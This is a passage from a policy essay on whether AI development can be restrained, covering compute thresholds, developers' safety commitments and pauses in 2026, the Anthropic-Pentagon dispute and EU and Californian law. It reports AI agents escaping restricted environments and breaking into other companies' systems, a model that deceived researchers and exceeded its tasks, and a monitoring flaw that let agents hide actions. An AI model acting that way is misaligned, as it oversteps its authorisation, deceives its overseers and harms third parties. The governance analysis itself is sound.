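Meanwhile, the largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year. At that pace, a frontier of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would reach about 1.25 × 10<sup>28</sup> in three years. By then, a government that wants to track the original capability would have to lower its threshold to 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> or less, while one that wants to supervise only the leading companies would have to raise it more than a hundredfold. A threshold left at 10<sup>26</sup> would serve neither purpose well. *Trends in Frontier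 AI Model Count* forecasts that about 81 released models will exceed it by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent range of 45 to 148.

However, small developers may benefit less than these rates imply. Earlier researchers had estimated that AI training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main inventions of that period, added estimates from other studies, and could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales. The biggest gain came from replacing the older LSTM design with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. This gain grew with scale. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach one level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one.

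Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has favoured developers with a lot of computing power. This somewhat eases concerns about amateurs, but does less to ease concerns about medium-sized companies, which can afford runs of 10<sup>24</sup> operations and so get much more of the benefit. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so applying the results to today's much larger models requires extrapolation.

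### How long does a lead last?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. More developers can afford a given capability (the access effect), and every developer gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect). The richest developers therefore usually reach a dangerous capability first, and by the time others reach it, the richest have more capable models. A norm that only the leading developers follow can delay a dangerous capability only until other developers reach it.

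That may not be long. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six months to a year. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so this is also a rough guide to how far open-weight models lag. Amodei had a reason to emphasise how close the race is, since he was explaining how a delay would hurt his company. But independent estimates are similar or shorter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. Late that year, Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models were within about 0.2 points of one another on a scale where the frontier rises 0.55 points a year, a gap of four to five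 months.

If every closed developer refused to release a dangerous capability, anyone with enough chips could probably still get it within about a year, unless the open-weight developers refused too. The lag might grow if the leaders slowed down, because followers copy their published methods and train on their models' answers. Even a few months' delay can help if defenders use it to fix software that a new model could attack. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes from this rapid spread that governments should give up on controlling all AI development and aim for "a modicum of order" at the frontier.

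### When AI systems do the research

AI models increasingly do the work of developing AI, but most arguments for steering AI through its developers assume that people do it. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Business Standard describes Claude Mythos 5 working more independently to design quantum circuits for eight computing tasks. The model proposed a design, received a score from an automatic evaluator and tried again, with no human involved between rounds. Some of the circuits were at least ten times better than published ones.

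Writing code is only part of research, and it is easier to give AI a problem that can be scored automatically than to have it choose what to study next. But even this much automation changes which decision points matter. If a model can speed up work on its successor, its developer gains a large advantage from internal use alone, and a norm that applies only at public release comes too late. Researchers who threaten to resign also have less influence if a model can do much of their work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that AI systems may take over research on efficiency fairly early, which would make compute thresholds go out of date even faster.

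Refusing one large training run also does not stop smaller experiments. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research while it delayed its next large run, and that Amodei expected this research to make up for some of the lost time. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he now wants developers to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and he prefers limits on capability to caps on computation.

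Regulators might try to preserve the old bottleneck by making everyone depend on a few large facilities. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warns that this could deprive people of useful systems and concentrate the industry further, which would make it easier for companies to capture their regulator, as Winner feared.

### Which lessons from past restraint carried over?

In 2022 Maas listed conditions that had helped states and firms give up technologies on their own: a long development time, an uncertain payoff, nothing profitable to sell along the way, a single institution owning the whole project, and public dislike of the technology. He thought these conditions were absent or weaker in AI.

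He was clearly right about profit. Developers sell each generation of models while they work on the next, and UA.News reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. He was also right about ownership, because no single body could now cancel or redirect research across the whole field. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military's research agency, could drop a ten-year programme to build thinking machines and spend the money on more practical computing because it owned the programme.

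Public aversion to AI has grown more than Maas's remark suggested. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. But unlike a reactor-powered bomber, AI is a product that people can dislike and still use every day.

Korzekwa wrote a year after Maas and was somewhat more hopeful. He expected social norms to keep their power, especially if the public came to see building AI in defiance of regulations as just as villainous as infecting patients without permission. He also expected the lessons of nuclear power to apply better if powerful AI needed large facilities that outsiders could easily track. Frontier developers still need such facilities, and the largest have become much harder to hide. But he warned that a data centre training an AI may look the same as one updating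 a search engine. This remains a problem, because satellite pictures can show that a building exists and is using power, but not what the chips inside are computing.

Korzekwa doubted that AI researchers could make their subject taboo, as climate scientists had done with geoengineering, because so many of them had already built careers on it. That doubt has held up, as the norms that have appeared since then mostly concern how to build and release models rather than whether to study them.

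He was unsure whether limits on deployment would slow the development of dangerous AI as they had slowed nuclear power. Developers can now learn a great deal from using their models internally, so a limit on release alone would probably slow them less than deployment limits slowed reactor builders. It would still cost them revenue they need for the next training run.

Korzekwa's most serious worry was that norms on AI might leave little room for failure. Someone who fears nuclear waste can think that halving the number of reactors roughly halves the danger. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, a norm that stopped nine out of ten developers would not be enough. Events since 2023 have not settled whether one system could do that, but the short lag between developers makes the worry more pressing.

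### Does anyone at a decision point really decide?

A follower of Ellul could accept this account of who controls each decision and still deny that any of these people has a choice. Like Ellul's factory manager choosing between two lathes, a chief executive who approves a training run may only be confirming a decision that competition has already forced. The order of the decisions adds to the pressure. A company that has ordered billions of dollars' worth of chips needs new models to pay for them, so refusing a training run is very expensive by the time its leaders discuss it.

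Amodei's own essays partly support this view. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) called the passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that refusing to build AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) said that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. These statements are compatible because Amodei claims far more freedom over how to build AI than over whether anyone does. Ellul could accept that much, since he never denied that engineers choose between methods. But a developer who chooses a much safer but slower way of building a model is doing what Ellul thought people would not do.

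An AI company can choose whether to release its own model without changing whether the public gets a similar one. Anthropic could have released the first Claude model but chose to wait, and in the meantime, in November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, so the delay looks like a real decision, but the public got a capable chatbot anyway.

Evidence that a developer made a real choice requires a case where safety and competitive advantage conflicted. A company gives up nothing by delaying a model that isn't ready or that it lacks the chips to run. The evidence is stronger if the company said in advance what would make it stop, and if the people who review its models have sometimes refused to approve one. Comparisons between developers are also useful, but only if they face similar pressure. A company that trails the frontier may publish its weights to win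 users, while a leader keeps them secret to protect its sales, and neither decision is strong evidence of the company's values. A better comparison would be a leader and a close rival that faced the same danger, where one held back for months and the other did not. Even then, the choice would have constrained the technology only if the rival also slowed down, or at least failed to fill the gap.

Outsiders also need a way to check whether laboratories have slowed down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories joined and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The mathematician Noah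 Giansiracusa told the magazine that he doubted the company really wanted to slow down.

Anthropic may soon test whether competition controls a company's decision to train a model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027. The six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead, but a company can lose that much and still be near the front. Amodei has said that he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the security work by then. If he did so after a rival had released a better model, it would be hard to argue that competition had made the decision for him.

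## Have AI developers kept their own safety commitments under pressure?

Outsiders can compare a company's promises with what it later does. Google and Anthropic both made well-known safety promises and later withdrew them. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped a good deal of work, mostly without having promised to.

### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter in April 2018 saying Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June the company said it would let the contract expire, and it published AI principles promising not to design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It was still willing to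 help armed forces with cybersecurity and training.

The Maven contract was reportedly worth less than $15 million at first, although internal emails suggested it might grow to $250 million a year. In October 2018, Google also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary certifications, so the pledge was probably not the only reason. The Pentagon lost little, since Palantir and other companies took over the work on Maven. By 2025, Palantir's contract had a ceiling of about $1.3 billion.

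In February 2025, Google deleted the list of AI applications it would not pursue, which dated from June 2018. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but does not rule out weapons. Five months later, the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI had already removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024.

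Google's employees had won the pledge by threatening to leave, and by 2025 that threat was weaker. The company had cut 12,000 jobs in 2023 and dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. By 2025 its rivals were also selling to the Pentagon. The pledge changed what Google did for several years, but there is no sign that it slowed the military's use of AI.

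### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to make them safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described this commitment as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". The policy also set out AI Safety Levels, which required the company to have matching safeguards in place once a model reached a given level of dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still used strong wording, calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

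The promise had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its third level of safeguards, which included better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. When it announced the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) said that the need to comply had pushed it to build these filters, and that the cost to the company was reasonable. It added that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy.

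But Anthropic also loosened the standard in the month it first had to meet it. Its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) lists a revision of 14 May 2025 stating that security at the third level did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but theft by an employee is one of the more likely ways for a model's weights to leak, so the change was more significant than "minor" suggests.

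Anthropic faced a harder test in early 2026. On 10 February it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was increasingly difficult to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its safety policy, which no longer included the promise to pause.

Anthropic explained that tests often could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models did well on most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial had not clearly shown that the risk was high, and by the time such trials finished, more powerful models were available. Meanwhile, the American government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also thought that a company acting alone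 might be unable to provide the safeguards the old policy required at higher levels. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had reported that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that a pause by one company might leave the world less safe, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stops while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same point to *Time*, in remarks repeated in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, saying he saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

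The argument could be correct in a particular case, but it depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals and its safety research being worth more than the time a pause would gain. Any developer can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". So it dropped the promise because it expected the promise to become too burdensome, before competition had forced it to do so. Expectations like this can make determinism self-fulfilling.

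Whether this counts as breaking a commitment depends on what people thought Anthropic had committed to. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. The employee conceded that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did to resist the Sirens. A critic commented on the post that Anthropic employees had used this exact comparison more than a dozen times and had invited people to hold the company to it. If so, Anthropic gained some trust from a promise that was weaker than its staff had described.

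In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic was giving up hard commitments altogether, but that doing so openly was more honest than quietly breaking them later or changing the rules just before a release.

Anthropic replaced the promise with published safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and reports every three to six months on the risks of its models. Outside experts must review some of these reports. The policy also contains commitments that apply only if Anthropic is confident that other developers are doing the same. These suit a race in which each firm would slow down if it trusted the others to do so, but they have no effect until someone can check what the others are doing. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it chose, but any company can do that, and rivals can't rely on it when deciding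 how fast to go.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it withheld

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger safeguards, both during development and before release, for a model that reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability. Since 2025 the framework has allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection.

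In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI then halted reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August, the company concluded that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It held back any work on Astra that did not meet new security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had slowed one of its own models because of cyber risks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

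According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the time to isolate its research computers more thoroughly from the internet and from one another. It also extended its monitoring, which had missed some training and evaluation runs in which models used tools. If the system now reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm; otherwise, they are expected to stop the work. The monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computation as the activity it covers. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

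OpenAI restarted its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on 28 August. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level but judged its safeguards good enough for release. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of improper requests for help with cyberattacks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. In a simulation of the July test, with the usual safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself, but the results suggest that the delay achieved something. The company released Astra with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted to a small group.

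Despite the new precautions, a research model used a configuration error in September to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI said it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October (ANI, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws in the software, which the company says it fixed.

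Late that month OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. People had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

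Anthropic also held back some work. At the end of August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, after its models had broken into real organisations. In November, it delayed pretraining by six weeks.

| Restraint in 2026 | When it began | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models for release | After the July incident | Two weeks |
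| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Before 18 August | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September | 11 days |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | Permanent, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments | Summer | Several weeks |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November | At least until January 2027 |

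The cancelled release is the strongest of OpenAI's cases, because the company had a better product almost ready to sell. Its customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an improved Astra, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have appeared. But OpenAI also had an ordinary commercial reason to cancel. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". A business that gives an AI agent access to its files wants the agent to stay within its instructions, and might have sued OpenAI or switched to another provider if the agent had exceeded them.

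There is little sign that OpenAI lost its competitive position. It said that GPT-6.2 Astra outperformed Anthropic's best Fable model on a benchmark of professional work. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) puts the margin at 5.5 percent and Astra's cost at a twentieth of the Fable model's. InfoCity also reports that OpenAI rated the new model Critical for cyberattacks and, for the first time in a public release, High for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 because of how it behaved, but released a model with capabilities at least as dangerous once it trusted the model's behaviour more.

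Outsiders could not see most of this while it was happening. OpenAI described the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended, and did not disclose the 1 October restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that wanted to slow down only while OpenAI did would not have known when to start again. The Straits Times also reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

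### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic kept a different commitment, with worse consequences for itself. The US Department of Defense began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy that limited what the military could do with it. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, citing the company's court filing, reports that in September 2025 the department demanded that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

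The department said it did not want to do either, but would not let a supplier decide which lawful operations it could carry out. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Formal notices under two laws followed on 4 March. The label stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Officials had previously associated the label with firms linked to foreign adversaries.

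Anthropic challenged each notice in a different court. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one and found that the department had violated the company's freedom of speech. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her conclusion that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

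ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns a supplier's conduct, not its motives. Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that the model might refuse a task the department considered necessary and covered by the contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

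On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed similar rulings. The ruling stands in the meantime, but it does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

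Anthropic's rival xAI had already accepted the department's terms for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order. Sam Altman said OpenAI's contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. But the contract also allowed the department to use the models for all lawful purposes, so its protections depended heavily on how officials interpreted existing law. After criticism, including from his own employees, Altman admitted the deal had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI and the department tightened the wording on surveillance. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's two limits.

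In the two-firm race described earlier, a penalty for dropping a safety check can lead both firms to keep it. Here the government penalised Anthropic for keeping its restrictions and gave business to more accommodating competitors, as Ellul would have expected. Anthropic still did not give in. It could afford to refuse because its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, while its share sale in November raised $81.3 billion. A smaller company that depended on defence work would have found it much harder to refuse.

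It's less clear whether the refusal changed what the military does. If the department meant what it said about surveillance and autonomous weapons, Anthropic's limits would have prevented little, and if it didn't, it could turn to another supplier. The limits may still have had an indirect effect, since OpenAI might not have asked for similar wording without the public argument over Anthropic's.

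### Calls to pace the frontier

In July 2026, some workers at AI companies also tried to influence the speed of the whole industry by publishing a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Google's employees had objected in 2018 to one contract, which Google could end by itself, but no single employer can change the pace of AI development. Signing a letter is also a much smaller sacrifice than refusing to work.

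In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, which implied that each company could judge for itself.

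Only the promise about evaluators described something a company could do by itself and others could check. Evaluators with real access could have reported OpenAI's restart on the day it happened. But neither company gave them the power to stop a training run, and either could end their access. The proposals to coordinate the pace of development were not binding, nor was the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House later that month.

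Altman had made a broader promise in August, when he told *Time*, in an interview quoted by Forkast, that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum". OpenAI's largest training run was on hold at the time, which was consistent with his statement, but the run resumed ten days later.

### Why did the companies hold back?

Most of the pauses came after harm. OpenAI stopped training in July and September because its models had already escaped their restricted environments, and Anthropic's summer pauses also followed break-ins. The August slowdown of Astra, which had attacked nobody, is a better example of foresight, as are the cancellation of GPT-6.1 before the public could use it and Anthropic's delay to pretraining. But all of these decisions came after the July incident, and the companies might have been less cautious without it. In early 2026, when there had been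 no such incident, Anthropic was lowering its commitments.

Legal liability and self-protection explain fairly well why developers paused work after incidents. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered losses might sue. Its first step in July was to stop research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, where another break-in was most likely to start. A company would do much of this even without a safety norm.

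A written norm probably made more difference to Astra in August. The Preparedness Framework had defined the Critical level before anyone built a model that reached it, and it required protection for such a model even during development, so anyone at OpenAI who wanted to slow down could appeal to an existing rule. But the rule also let OpenAI decide for itself when the protection was sufficient, and it did so within four weeks.

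Fear of regulation explains less, at least in the United States. Anthropic gave the lack of federal action as a reason for weakening its policy. The part of the government that put the most pressure on a developer in 2026 wanted fewer restrictions. OpenAI chose to tell the White House about the Astra delay, and may have hoped that visible caution would make strict laws seem unnecessary. But a company with that motive would have reason to announce its pauses promptly, and OpenAI was slow to report some of its own.

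None of these pressures explains why Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. No court was likely to hold it liable for lawful military operations, and giving in would have ended its conflict with the government. Concern for its reputation may have contributed, since the company recruits scarce researchers and sells to customers who care about its image. But Anthropic could not have known in February that refusing would do it more good than harm, and it had already conceded every restriction except the two it considered most important. The most natural explanation is that its leaders and staff believed those two restrictions were right.

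The companies' pauses in 2026 were also short compared with the usual gap of a few months between the leading developers. No developer has yet given up as much by pausing as Anthropic did by holding back its first Claude model in 2022.

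## Can law and agreements between states bind all the competitors?

A company that pauses alone can lose customers to one that continues, but a law that binds both can remove that risk. Suppose two firms each sell an AI service for 100, and outside safety tests would add 5 to the cost. If only one firm pays for tests, it must charge more than its rival or earn less. If the law makes both pay, both can charge 105, and although they may sell slightly less, neither gains an advantage over the other. DuPont stopped resisting limits on CFCs for much the same reason.

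A common rule does not relieve competitive pressure if competitors lose little by breaking it, or if it doesn't cover some rivals or activities. The companies it binds may also weaken it over time, as Winner warned. The European Union's AI Act has run into all of these problems.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act became law in 2024 and applies to anyone who sells AI in the EU, wherever the seller is based. One part covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers of the most advanced ones, by default those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says they must also notify it once they know they are developing such a model.

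These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

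So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. In late August its AI Office sent two sets of formal requests, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists that the office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their escaped agents. Both had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but she wanted to know how many there had been and which had affected Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she admitted the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and said the companies themselves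 sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

The Commission has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

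### What is a fine of 3 percent worth?

The maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a larger company, the maximum fine is about eleven days' turnover.

Suppose a developer skips a required safety measure to release a model early, and this raises its revenue by 10 percent until the date on which it could have released the model lawfully. The extra revenue equals the maximum fine after about 110 days. If the developer sees only a one in four chance of paying the maximum, the extra revenue covers the expected fine after about 27 days. Both periods are longer if only profit is counted, but shorter if some customers stay after rivals catch up.

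The Commission calculates the maximum fine from the previous financial year's turnover, which favours fast-growing companies. If a developer's revenue has tripled since then, the maximum is 1 percent of its current revenue, or less than four days' worth. In the two-firm race described earlier, the expected penalty had to be almost a third of the prize before both firms kept their safety checks. If the prize is leadership of the industry, a fine of this size is far below that threshold.

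Losing access to the EU market could cost a developer much more than a fine. A developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU would lose more than the maximum fine after about 55 days of exclusion. A full year would cost it 73 days' worth of worldwide revenue. But the Commission will probably hesitate to cut off a model that European businesses depend on, and the United States might retaliate. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg warns that formal probes could increase the tension.

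### Does the Act cover a model that nobody has released?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Huxiu's legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a strict reading, most of the developer's duties begin only when it offers the model to others in the EU.

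Lawyers dispute how far the exclusion goes, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) sets out four readings under which the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The memorandum also examines exceptions that could defeat these readings, especially the one for scientific research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model escapes the Act because it is used only in-house. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that similar incidents in future may fall outside the reporting duty.

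The Commission may have found a way around the problem. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If courts reject that theory, a developer could use a dangerous model to build its successor and have few obligations under EU law until it sold one of them, a gap that may matter more than the size of the fine.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

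The Act's other main part covers "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or form part of medical devices. Its duties were to begin in August 2026 for most of these systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports the official reasons for the delay as late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up the responsible authorities.

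The political reason for the postponement was competitiveness. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, among them Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules were holding European companies back. The Commission later presented the postponement as part of a plan to cut businesses' administrative costs by billions of euros. More than 100 civil society groups objected that the plan weakened people's rights to benefit industry.

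The companies were right to complain about the missing standards, since nobody can show that they comply with a standard that does not exist. Their argument about foreign rivals is weaker, because an American firm selling recruitment software in Germany has to meet the same rules as a German one. The argument is stronger for companies that use AI. A bank in Frankfurt that must follow expensive procedures when it scores borrowers may compete with a bank in New York that does not have to.

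The postponement could also have a lasting effect. Legal 500 explains that the duties will cover a system put on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that sells a hiring program to private employers in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years, and has a reason not to redesign the program. A company that spent money preparing for 2026 gained no advantage over a rival that waited.

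However, the Omnibus did not change the powers over general-purpose models, and it added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7 percent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Few respectable businesses stood to lose money from it. European governments have therefore been firmest where competitive pressure was weak, and have given way on rules that would have cost many European companies money.

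### State laws and a voluntary accord in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law, so some states have written their own. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days, and send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They may not punish employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year.

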